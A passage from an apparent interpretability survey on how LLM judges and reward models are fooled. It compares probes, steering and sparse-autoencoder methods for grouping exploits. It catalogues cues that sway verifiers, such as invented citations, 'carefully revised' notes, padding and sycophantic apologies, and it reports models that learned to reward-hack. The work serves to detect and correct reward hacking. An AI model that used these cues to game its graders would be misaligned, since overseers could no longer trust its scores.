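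Steering along this direction also shifted the model's classification of news headlines as positive or negative. Steering changed the choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". On simple claims about alphabetical order, positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.995 with positions along a separately fitted truth direction. Eight models had a similar direction, which was most stable between 42% and 74% of their depth.

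The correlation of 0.995 is not very surprising, because the model is about to answer at the last token, and any direction that separates "yes" from "no" would do well there. In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than it matched the correct ones. It therefore seems to represent the model's verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. If so, a judge's activations would move along the axis in much the same way whether it accepts a false proof or a valid one. However, the models in this study assessed short statements and did not grade long answers.

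### Why exploits look alike near the output

If a verifier has a dominant evaluative axis, every successful exploit moves the activations along it, which can make unrelated exploits look nearly identical. Suppose that in a late layer, exploits A and B each shift the activation by 3 units along the axis and 1 unit in a direction of their own, with all three directions at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 9/10 = 0.9. In an earlier layer, where each exploit shifts the activation by only 0.2 units along the axis and still 1 unit in its own direction, the similarity is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04. A clustering algorithm would group the same two exploits together in the late layer and separate them in the earlier one.

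Vasava and Jiang observed this kind of convergence in real judges. They inserted eight types of error into news summaries, including wrong prepositions, swapped names and altered numbers. The judges were Themis and Prometheus, two 32-layer models that their developers had fine-tuned for grading. Near the altered words, the effects of patching attention differed by error type. For a wrong preposition, they spread over the next two or three tokens in the first ten layers. For a swapped name or altered number, they were concentrated on the altered token in the middle layers.

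At the last token, these differences largely disappeared. In layers 13 to 15 of Themis, attention brought in information about every type of error, and later MLPs turned it into a rating. For all eight types, the rating became visible at the same depth, layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. After those layers, the types still differed in their ratings, with Themis giving a 2 for swapped names and a 4 for wrong verb tenses. Clustering activations from those layers would probably sort errors by how severely the judge penalised them.

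These were real errors that lowered the score, so the result carries over to exploits only by analogy. The result also doesn't imply that the earliest layers are best, because the patterns near the altered words may reflect what kind of word changed. Grouping by those patterns would then only reproduce the surface types that the analysis is supposed to replace. The layers in between are more promising because the verifier has begun to combine the cue with the rest of the answer but has not yet reduced it to a verdict.

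### Choosing the layer, the token and the method

No single layer works for every verifier. The Reward Lens finds the score gap late because it measures only movement along w, while Lu and colleagues found a direction for the verdict much earlier by deriving it from the data. It is safer to patch whole layers first and see how the cancelled fraction changes with depth. Researchers can then compute signatures at several depths, each with and without the component along the evaluative axis. If two exploits' signatures are similar only when that component is included, the exploits may have nothing in common except that they succeed.

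The last token is the obvious place to start because the score comes from there. If the exploit is a distinct piece of text, such as a citation, its tokens should have their own signature. Vasava and Jiang patched a window of six tokens starting at the altered word and found only weak attention effects there for four of the eight error types. They believe the comparison happened outside the window, so a weak result near the cue doesn't rule out that the verifier used it. An exploit that changes the tone of a whole answer isn't confined to a short window like this.

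Patching also requires the two texts to line up. If the exploit contains an extra sentence, every later word is at a different position, and copying by position inserts the wrong activations. Researchers can match words instead of positions, or pad the control to the exploit's length. If the judge writes out its reasoning, the exploit may also act through that reasoning. Lu and colleagues found that steering along their axis changed the written justification as well as the answer. Researchers can measure the effect first with the reasoning held fixed, then with the judge writing it again.

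A sensible approach is to search with an approximation that takes little compute, then confirm the results with exact patching. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, a study of how models refuse harmful requests, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) patched every layer to find the five with the largest effects. They applied attribution patching to the parts within those layers, then used exact patching on the MLPs and the five highest-ranked attention heads. The same procedure would work for a verifier, but a search for groups should not keep only the parts with the largest average effects, because a part that matters for one small family of exploits may have a low average.

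Zhang and Wang offer a way to find doubtful estimates before any patching. With δ for the activation difference and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the first term that the straight line omits has the size ½|δᵀHδ|. They divide it by the size of the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇r·δ|)

If R is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Computing the omitted term takes one more backward pass, and adding it to the estimate corrects part of the error. On one GPT-2 task, correcting only the parts that R flagged achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the compute.

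This correction is less accurate when the curve saturates. For f = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, R is 2.5, which clearly signals a problem, but the corrected estimate is only 0.118, compared with a true change of 0.993. In the earlier example with a completely flat curve, the second derivative is also zero, so the correction changes nothing. Zhang and Wang handle strong curvature by dividing the path into several steps, which makes the method similar to integrated gradients. Their main tests changed a single token or swapped names, whereas an exploit may rewrite much of an answer. Agreement with patching also varies by model, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one robot-control model. Researchers should therefore patch a random sample of the verifier's parts, including some that attribution ranked low, before computing signatures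 for hundreds of exploits.

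## Finding the direction each exploit pushes with probes

Patching and attribution show where in the verifier an exploit takes effect. Two exploits can change the same layer in different ways, so researchers also need the direction in which each one moves the activations. For a single exploit, this is Δh, the difference from its matched control, here taken at any chosen layer and token. Because Δh also includes rewriting errors, researchers collect many exploit-control pairs that they believe involve the same kind of exploit and estimate a single direction from all of them. Estimators differ in what they treat as noise, so the choice of estimator affects which exploits look related.

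### Estimating a direction from pairs

The simplest estimate is the mean difference, which is the average of Δh over all pairs. Fein and colleagues used it for their probes. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that if every exploit of a kind adds the same vector to its control's activation, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly. The method therefore assumes a single shift. If half the exploits shift the activation by (2, 0) and half by (0, 2), the mean is (1, 1), a direction in which no exploit moved the activation.

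Outliers are another problem. Suppose four exploits shift the activation by (1, 0) and a fifth by (0, 10). The mean, (0.8, 2), points mostly towards the outlier. The geometric median is the vector v with the smallest total distance to all the differences:

v = argmin Σ ‖Δhᵢ − v‖

In this example, the geometric median is exactly (1, 0). Using it assumes that the majority is typical, which is a drawback when searching for groups. If 60 exploits share one shift and 40 share another, the geometric median equals the shift of the 60 and gives no sign of the second group.

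Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences vary most. It suits exploits that shift the activation along one line by different amounts. However, PCA normally starts by subtracting the average difference, which removes whatever shift the exploits share. If three exploits shift the activation by (3, −2), (3, 0) and (3, 2), they share a shift of 3 along the first axis, but PCA returns the second axis. *EasySteer* (2025), a software library for steering, includes a variant that measures both members of each pair from their own midpoint, and in this example it returns the first axis. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, since v and −v fit equally well, so *EasySteer* chooses the sign that gives the positive examples the higher average projection.

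The last approach ignores the pairing. It puts all the exploits' activations in one class and all the controls' in another, fits a plane that separates the classes, and takes the direction at right angles to the plane, called its normal. Logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs) both produce such a plane. So does linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which has an explicit formula:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

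Here Δμ is the difference between the two class means, and Σ is the within-class covariance, which LDA assumes is the same for both classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which answers vary a lot within each class.

The normal can include changes that the exploit never made. Suppose an exploit raises the first entry of the activation by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Both entries also vary with the topic of the answer, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. LDA then returns (1, −0.8), up to scale. It gives the second entry a negative weight because subtracting that entry cancels much of the variation due to topic. This makes the exploit easier to detect, but it wrongly suggests that the exploit lowers the second entry. The cosine similarity between the LDA direction and the mean difference is only 0.78.

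### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters. They computed a series of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to LDA's, and as λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. They used the directions to detect truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, and to steer the models at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally.

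Detection worked best when λ was about as large as the average variance within the classes, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. On truthfulness, the best detector changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. On sentiment, the two steered about equally well. None of these models was acting as a verifier, so the size of the gap may be different in verifiers, but its cause applies to any model whose activations vary for reasons unrelated to the exploit.

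The directions also diverge more when the classes overlap more. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.99 between the logistic regression and mean-difference directions for compassion in a Llama model. For honesty in a Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more, the cosine was 0.80. Across 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering was more reliable when the two classes were further apart, whichever linear direction it used to measure the gap.

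But a probe that detects an exploit accurately may use a direction that has no influence on the score. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) fitted a probe to detect when an error propagated through a model's reasoning. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the error rate no more than adding a random direction. The mean difference is the better default for signatures because it describes what changed, while a separating plane is better for flagging new exploits.

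### Seven types of cue in LLM judges

Xu and colleagues applied all of these estimators to LLM judges. They collected answers from six models to 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, covering subjects from school mathematics to medicine and social bias. They made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for each of seven types of cue: the claimed source (GPT-4 or GPT-2), length, the opinion of earlier reviewers, citations, tone, a note on whether anyone had revised the answer, and the author's social identity. Seven judges scored the results from 1 to 10. For three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, the researchers also recorded the last token's activation at every layer. Most of the detailed results are for Llama.

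Human raters compared original and altered answers for six of the seven types. On a five-point scale where 3 means equal quality, the averages were between 2.94 and 2.99, so quality differences can't explain the changes in score.

Most of these changes were penalties. Depending on the judge, unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points. Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, even after the researchers left out the two types that tended to backfire. In Llama, the only favourable cue with a substantial effect was a note that somebody had carefully revised the answer, which raised the average from 5.84 to 6.61. That makes it the only clear exploit among the fourteen cues. Most of the directions in this study therefore describe how a judge underrates an answer, and exploits may not simply reverse this process. A note that most reviewers disliked the answer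 lowered its score by 1.56 points, the largest effect in the study, but a note that they liked it did not raise the score.

Xu and colleagues estimated the directions using only pairs whose scores differed in the expected way by at least two points. They computed the mean, geometric median and first principal component of the differences within these pairs. They also used LDA, logistic regression and a linear SVM to separate the unaltered answers from the altered answers whose activations were most unusual.

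At layer 25 of 32, the three estimates from paired differences had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.98 with each other, and the three plane normals had 0.91 to 0.95. Between the two families, the similarity was only 0.55 to 0.65. This is far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Still, a direction from one family accounts for only 30% to 42% of the squared length of a direction from the other. Xu and colleagues interpret the overlap as two independent methods converging on a common axis, but the methods are not fully independent because both families draw on the same successful cues. The gap is consistent with the normals tilting away from directions in which ordinary answers vary, although the use of different examples may also contribute. Researchers should use one estimator for all signatures, because otherwise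 two directions for the same exploit may look less alike than directions for two different exploits.

Xu and colleagues subtracted the average before running PCA, so the direction PCA found could have been at right angles to the mean difference, as in the example above. The two directions nearly coincided, which suggests that the successful pairs of a type differed mainly in how far they moved along a shared direction.

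For the five types Xu and colleagues measured, the first principal component explained only 39% to 47% of the variance among the differences, the first three explained 71% to 79%, and the first five 83% to 89%. They conclude that each type occupies three to five dimensions and that "the bias direction" is shorthand for the main one. Exploits that share a main direction may therefore split into subgroups along the smaller dimensions. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) suggests that judges represent self-preference, the tendency to favour their own answers, nonlinearly or along several directions. Its steering vectors corrected many biased votes but also reversed many in which the judge had been right to prefer its own answer.

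The types also became easier to distinguish in deeper layers. On two-dimensional maps of the differences, notes about disapproving reviewers and notes about a disreputable author moved further apart between layers 5 and 25, although both lowered the score. This is compatible with the convergence that Vasava and Jiang observed near the output, because differences that share a large component can still form separate clusters if they also have smaller components specific to each type.

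Directions from one judge correspond only loosely to those in another. Xu and colleagues rotated the activations of the three open judges into alignment on 500 shared questions, then compared the directions for three types of cue and found cosines between 0.47 and 0.62. Sadeghi and Becker found that detection transfers between models better than steering. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe, while steering with a transferred mean difference had 44% to 93% of the effect of steering with the target model's own. A direction found in one verifier may therefore help detect the same cue in another, but it is safer to estimate it again before steering.

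### Steering with the right, the wrong and a random direction

To test whether the directions affect scores, Xu and colleagues steered the judge with them, one layer at a time. They looked for the strength with the greatest effect among those that kept at least 93% of outputs valid scores and let the judge rank the answers at least as consistently as when it saw the written cue.

Steering worked both ways. Adding a direction to unaltered answers shifted their scores as the cue would have. Subtracting it from altered answers closed 52% to 62% of the gap to the original scores for the three types tested, and 45% to 54% on pairs not used to estimate the direction. This is a substantial effect, but well short of the near-complete recovery described in the paper's main text. Having a language model rewrite the answer to neutralise the cue closed only 9% to 15% of the gap.

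Any large enough push might disrupt the judge, so the researchers repeated the experiment with random directions, using the same layer and strength. The cue directions shifted scores about 6 to 11 times as far as the random ones. The abstract describes the difference as an order of magnitude, but only one of the six types reached a factor of ten.

A direction that points even moderately along the readout direction will move the score further than a random one, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the readout. The researchers therefore also ran a swap control, which produced the earlier figures for citations and reviewers' opinions. For each of four unfavourable types, they kept the answers, the layer and the strength that worked best for the type's own direction. They then replaced that direction with each of the other three, scaled to the same length,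 and averaged the shifts.

If the directions were nothing but the readout direction, a substitute would work as well as the original. If the types had nothing in common, a substitute would do no better than a random direction. Neither was the case:

| Unfavourable cue | Own direction | Average of three other types | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproving reviewers | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
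| Disreputable author | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Doubtful citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Unrevised answer | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The numbers are shifts in points on the ten-point scale. A type's own direction moved scores roughly 2 to 2.5 times as far as the substitutes did, and the substitutes moved scores 2.8 to 4.5 times as far as random directions did. The types therefore appear to overlap only partly.

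The four directions differ in more than how strongly they push the score, assuming the four sets of answers are about equally easy to push. If strength were the only difference, the weakest direction would do worse than the average of the other three, but every direction beat that average.

The citation row is not a fair comparison, because its own direction came from logistic regression at layer 30 while the substitutes came from PCA at layer 31. The best PCA direction for citations, in an earlier layer, shifted scores by only 0.84 points. The argument holds without this row. Even if the citation direction had no effect as a substitute, the weakest of the other three directions could be at most 1.5 times as strong as the average of its three substitutes, because two of those three substitutes would be at least as strong as it was. The actual ratios were all above 2. However, the control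 covers only cues that lower scores, and only one judge.

Steering shows that adding a direction is enough to change the score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the written cue normally works through that direction. Steering also shifted scores about twice as far as the written cues did, which is some reason for caution. For example, the note about disapproving reviewers shifted scores by 1.66 points, while its direction shifted them by 3.43. A closer test would push the activations only as far as successful cues move them and check whether the score changes as much as it does with those cues. Nulling the direction would test whether an exploit needs it.

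### Predicting which answers a judge will misgrade

Xu and colleagues also used the directions to predict when a cue would lower Llama's score by at least one point. They projected each layer's activation onto the LDA and logistic-regression directions and trained a logistic regression on these projections. The training questions came from six benchmarks. The predictor reached an AUC of 0.87 on new questions from those six and 0.82 on the other three, which cover social reasoning, social bias and graduate-level science.

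A more flexible predictor, made of many small decision trees, did better on familiar benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.90, but fell to 0.75 on the unfamiliar ones. It used about 120 features, including the activation's position along the main directions in which ordinary answers vary. These positions probably depend on subject matter, so the trees could learn that certain subjects go with certain failures, which stops working when the subject changes. The simpler predictor used only the cue directions, which kept most of their meaning. The difference also appeared with five other sets of three held-out benchmarks, where the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.83 for the simpler predictor and between 0.73 and 0.76 for the trees.

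GPT-4o-mini predicted the same failures from the text with an AUC of about 0.63. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of activations, because GPT-4o-mini was given no training examples while the other predictors were trained on thousands. A classifier trained on the text with the same labels would be a fairer comparison. The activation-based predictor may also have succeeded partly by recognising the type of cue. Disapproving reviewers lowered an answer's score by 1.56 points on average and an emotional tone by only 0.07, so knowing the type helps to predict a drop. Researchers would need the AUC within each type to learn why one answer with a given cue fails and another doesn't.

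### Known types and new exploits

Every direction in this section depends on how the examples were labeled. Xu and colleagues grouped the pairs before looking at the activations, so their study shows that known types can be told apart inside a judge, but not that there are seven groups or that any of the seven is a single group. When two mechanisms share a label, the estimator blends their directions or finds the direction of the more common one. It also produces two directions for a single mechanism that has two labels, and differences in wording may be enough to keep those directions apart.

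Labelled groups are also easy to separate in a high-dimensional space. In 4,096 dimensions, a plane can separate almost any set of up to 4,097 points, even with random labels. Separation is therefore evidence only on pairs left out of the fit, preferably pairs from another dataset. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied seven biases in question-answering models and tested each direction on a dataset left out of the fit.

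Researchers can check whether the exploits in a type belong together by splitting the type and estimating a direction for each part. For example, they might estimate one direction from citations of invented papers and another from citations of real but irrelevant ones. If these two directions differ as much as those for citations and reviewers' opinions do, "citation exploit" probably shouldn't be treated as a single type.

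Known directions can also help describe an exploit that nobody has labelled. Researchers can write its Δh as a weighted sum of the known directions plus a remainder, and use the weights as a short signature. They have to fit the weights jointly because the directions overlap. Suppose the known directions are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an exploit shifts the activation by 2v₂ = (1.2, 1.6). Projecting the shift on each direction separately gives 1.2 and 2, which wrongly suggests that the exploit belongs partly to the first type. A joint least-squares fit gives the correct weights, 0 and 2, with no remainder. For a real exploit, a large remainder means that the known directions leave much of the change unexplained, and describing that part requires a method that doesn't depend on labels.

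## Describing exploits by sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually learns tens of thousands of feature directions. It learns them from the verifier's activations alone, so they don't depend on how researchers labelled the exploits. Researchers can then describe an exploit by the features whose activity it changes and by how much each change adds to the score.

### Training an SAE on a verifier

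Researchers run the verifier on a large amount of text and store one layer's activations. The SAE's encoder turns each activation h into a list of feature activities f:

f = TopK(ReLU(W(h − b_dec) + b_enc))

The decoder then builds an approximation of h from these activities:

ĥ = b_dec + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here W, b_dec and b_enc are learned, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. ReLU sets negative activities to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Training minimizes the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Because the SAE can use only a few features for each activation, it achieves the lowest error when each feature stands for something that recurs in many texts.

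Another design penalizes total activity instead of fixing k. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) used this design with eight times as many features as the activation has entries. In the one layer whose training it plots, about 3,600 features were still active on average at the end of training. The activation has 4,096 entries, so this description is hardly shorter than the original. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept only 64 of 16,384 features active, which makes it much easier to see what an answer changed.

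An SAE trained only on web pages may have no feature for what exploits do, because exploits can look very different from that text. Researchers can add exploits to the SAE's training text, as long as they leave out the ones reserved for later tests.

A reconstruction can be accurate overall but wrong along the readout direction w, the only direction the head reads. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, therefore penalise errors in the score separately:

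loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(w·h − w·ĥ)²

where λ sets how much the second term counts.

### How much each feature adds to the score

Suppose the SAE reads the vector that feeds a linear reward head. Write e for the reconstruction error h − ĥ, so that h = b_dec + Σ fᵢdᵢ + e. Substituting this into r = w·h + b gives

r = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·e + constant

The weight w·dᵢ is the same for every text. Subtracting the matched control's score from the exploit's removes the constant:

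Δr = Σ Δfᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·Δe

Each feature's share of the gain is the change in its activity times its weight. The shares add up to the gain minus the part that falls in the reconstruction error. The same calculation works for a judge's yes/no verdict, with the judge's readout direction as w.

Here is an invented exploit whose score is 2.5 points above its control's:

| Feature | Change in activity | Weight (w·d) | Share of the gain |
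|---|---|---|---|
| Reference present | +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Confident tone | +1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hedging | −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Numbered list | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The shares add up to 2.2, and the other 0.3 points are in the reconstruction error. Only the product of a feature's change between control and exploit and its influence on the score shows what raised this score. Selecting by change alone would pick the numbered list, which doesn't affect the head's output, and selecting by influence alone would pick refusal, which the exploit didn't change. The hedging row is easy to miss because the exploit gains these 0.4 points by avoiding hedging, which the verifier penalises.

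The choice of measure also affects which exploits are grouped together. Suppose two exploits both add a numbered list, which raises the list feature's activity by 4. One also raises the reference feature by 2, and the other raises the tone feature by 2. Their cosine similarity is 16/20 = 0.8 when measured by changes in activity, so a clustering algorithm would probably put them together, but it is 0 when measured by shares. The weights alone can't group exploits on the same verifier, because they are identical for all of them.

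*What's In My Human Feedback?*, which uses SAEs to explain preference data, similarly distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference for an attribute only if the attribute differs between the answers being compared, and annotators may still not care about an attribute that often differs.

At earlier layers, the gradient of the score replaces w, so a feature's share becomes Δfᵢ(∇r·dᵢ), summed over all the tokens where the feature's activity changes. This is attribution patching applied to features, and it has the same problem with saturation. Because the gradient varies with the text, a feature no longer has one fixed weight. Researchers can check a share with activation patching by subtracting only Δfᵢdᵢ from the exploit's activation. This leaves the error e in place, so the test doesn't also measure the effect of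 a poor reconstruction. The measured effects may not add up to the gain, because later layers can combine features.

The shares are therefore exact only at the vector that feeds the head, which is also where unrelated exploits tend to look most alike.

### Features that differ between two sets of texts

Song and colleagues selected features by difference. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and trained an SAE on every layer of two such models with 7 billion parameters. They labelled a step as hacked if it was mathematically wrong but scored highly, and as normal otherwise. One hacked step, which required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, scored 0.973. For each feature, they computed

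t = (mean activity in hacked steps − mean activity in normal steps) / standard error

and kept the features for which t was above 4 or below −4.

This comparison has no matched controls. All the hacked steps scored highly by definition, while the normal steps included wrong ones with low scores. A feature that activates whenever a step scores highly, even deservedly, could therefore pass the test. The threshold also becomes easier to pass as the sample grows. With 100,000 steps in each class, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would give a t-statistic of about 4.5.

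To correct the scores, Song and colleagues set the selected features to a value z, rebuilt the activation and let the reward model score it. They repeated this for a range of values and averaged the results:

adjusted score = Σ P(z) × (score with the features set to z)

where P(z) is how often the value z occurs in the data. The adjusted score no longer depends on how active the features were in the step itself.

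The researchers then used the adjusted scores to guide a search that keeps the four best partial solutions at each step. Accuracy, averaged over three solution-writing models and both reward models, rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems. The correction lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed those of normal steps. Editing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores of either kind of step, so the effect of the correction doesn't come from rebuilding the activation.

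Still, 0.04 is small compared with the scores of the hacked steps printed in the paper, which were above 0.8. The selected features seem to explain only a little of what fooled these models. Accuracy can improve anyway, because a small change can reverse the order of two candidates with similar scores.

Shi and colleagues also selected features by difference, but from pairs of answers to the same prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into reward models, using about 102,000 pairs that mostly concern safety, and trained an SAE three-quarters of the way through the layers. Write a⁺ for a feature's total activity over the preferred answers and a⁻ for its total over the rejected ones. Its contrast score was

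s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

where the constant C stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating.

They tested these features by altering the training data. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the features separated the two answers, reversed the preference label of the top pairs, and trained a new reward model on the result. These are the benchmark scores of the smaller model after they had reversed 5% of the labels:

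| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random pairs | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Pairs with the largest reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Pairs ranked by the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing labels damaged safety the most when the pairs were ranked by the features, and it left chat performance intact, so the features pick out the pairs that teach safety. The result also depended on the SAE's training text: reversing 0.5% of the labels lowered safety to 83.1, but only to 91.1 when the SAE was trained on web text alone. In the opposite experiment, deleting the pairs that ranked lowest by the features raised safety to at most 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one.

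However, these experiments train new reward models and never edit the original's features, so they are only indirect evidence of how the original computes its scores. Shi and colleagues tested this more directly in a small steering experiment. They multiplied one safety feature's activity by five, which raised the scores of preferred answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The feature can therefore affect the score, but the near-zero effect on chat may only mean that the feature was inactive there, since multiplying zero activity by five changes nothing.

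Anyone who groups exploits by feature names also needs to check those names. Shi and colleagues use the name "harmful or unsafe content" for a feature that is more active in rejected answers, but GPT-4o's explanation of the same feature describes text that urges people to avoid such content.

### A reward model built on features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the reconstruction error by making the SAE part of the verifier. They trained an SAE halfway through a Llama-3 model, discarded all later layers, and attached a linear head to the feature activities:

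r = Σ fᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is a learned weight. They call the design SARM. They kept the encoder fixed while training the head and the layers below it on pairs of answers. Because the head never uses a reconstruction, the shares Δfᵢvᵢ add up exactly to an exploit's gain, even though the SAE sits in the middle of the original model.

The design did not reduce accuracy. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark Nadaf used, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork reward model built on a Llama of the same size. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues also built a preference model on an SAE, designed for limited training resources.

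To show that the features control the score, Zhang and colleagues took the feature most closely tied to safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for safe answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers. Because the score is a linear sum, it has to rise wherever the feature is active, so the experiment mainly shows which answers activate the feature.

The feature with the largest weight may also not be the one behind an exploit. The paper prints the weights of two rewarded features and two penalised ones, and all four are between 0.0007 and 0.0009 in size, so differences in their shares would come almost entirely from how active they are. One of the rewarded features is labelled "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include a stock closing line that invites further questions. If an exploit gained points by adding such lines, the list of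 shares would show those points under "ethical considerations".

SARM is also a new verifier, so a developer who wants to group exploits against an existing reward model still has to train an SAE on that model.

### Combining activity and influence

The earliest work on reward models already combined activity and influence. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues briefly tried sparse coding on very small models in *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation*. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) then studied a preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on each of six layers. From a dataset of about 155,000 answer pairs, they selected the 2,000 with the largest gaps in reward.

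The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much the reward would change without each feature, and kept the 300 with the largest estimates. They then removed these one at a time and ran the model again, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to test all 32,000. From the features that remained, they guessed what the model rewarded or penalised, and wrote new answers to test those guesses. The model penalised web addresses so heavily that an answer containing one could score lower than an irrelevant fact. It also gave a much higher reward when the assistant apologised and agreed with a user who had wrongly corrected it.

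Removing the features often eliminated only part of the effect. For the false apologies, removing three features lowered the reward, but it stayed well above that of an ordinary answer. For web addresses, removing the five most important features did not close the gap. One likely reason is that the SAE had split a single concept into several features. The features for parts of a web address pointed in similar directions, and the researchers may not have found them all.

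Another possible reason is that the compared answers differed in more than one way. In Riggs's example, shortening an answer may also remove the full stop at the end, and this model rewarded punctuation. SAE features can show which other reward-relevant properties changed between an exploit and its control, so researchers can correct the control before computing a signature.

In the discussion below the post, a reader asked whether reading the highest-scoring answers would have revealed the same faults, a comparison the study does not include. Riggs also reported failures there, including features for film titles and famous names that did not work as expected. The SAE for layer 20, the deepest layer covered, reconstructed the activations poorly, and the researchers suspected that activations in late layers may not be sparse sums of features. If this holds for other verifiers, SAEs may be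 worst at describing the vector where the shares are exact.

Beigi and colleagues used the shares themselves, but on a substitute for the verifier. They assumed access only to a language model trained against some reward and to the version from before that training. They trained a network to recognise the trained model's answer among four answers from the earlier version:

P(answer i) = exp R(i) / Σ exp R(j)

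R is the network's score. If training made answers more likely according to their reward, the properties that distinguish the trained model's answers are the ones the reward favoured. On five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real scores. This makes the method useful when nobody outside the developer can inspect the verifier. But a network can reproduce a verifier's scores using different internal features, so groups of exploits found in one may not exist in the other.

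They trained an SAE on the vector that feeds this network's head. For each feature, they averaged the share fᵢ(w·dᵢ) over a set of known hacked answers and compared it with ordinary answers:

Hᵢ = (average share in hacked answers − average share in ordinary answers) / standard deviation in ordinary answers

They selected features with a positive average share in hacked answers and an H above 2. The weight w·dᵢ multiplies every term in the fraction except a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero, so it almost cancels. Selection therefore depends on the difference in activity rather than the size of the share. The weight only has to be positive, so a feature with a weight of 0.001 passes about as easily as one with a weight of 1.

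The rule can also miss whole kinds of exploit. Activities are never negative, so a feature with a negative weight can't have a positive share in any single answer. The rule would therefore select no feature for an exploit that works by avoiding a penalty, as in the hedging row above. Averaging also hides small families. If a feature rises by ten standard deviations in a tenth of the hacked answers and stays at its usual level in the rest, H is only 1. Computing Δfᵢ(w·dᵢ) for each pair of exploit and control avoids both problems.

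Beigi and colleagues do use the weights in the next step, when they add up the shares of the selected features. The size of this sum separated hacked answers from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 in three settings, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. They then trained language models with a penalty on the sum. In a setting with a known true reward, the gap between the proxy and the true reward shrank from 1.86 to 0.41. In another setting, the model refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%. The selected features evidently contain much of what the models had learned to exploit, even though the selection rule is imperfect.

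### From features to groups of exploits

Beigi and colleagues come closest to grouping exploits by feature. They found 22 features for exploits that make answers longer and had GPT-4o describe each one from the hacked passages that activated it most. They merged features with similar descriptions into four families: verbose elaboration (8 features), restatement (6), unnecessary caveats (5) and padding with lists (3). For models that refuse too much, they grouped 19 features into three families in the same way.

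These are groups of features, and one long-winded answer could activate all four. GPT-4o also saw only hacked passages when describing the features, so one that responds to any list, including useful ones, would look like a feature for padding. The penalty's success doesn't show that the families are separate weaknesses, because the penalty covers all selected features at once. To test this, the researchers would have to suppress one family, such as restatement, and check whether answers padded with caveats still gained as much as before.

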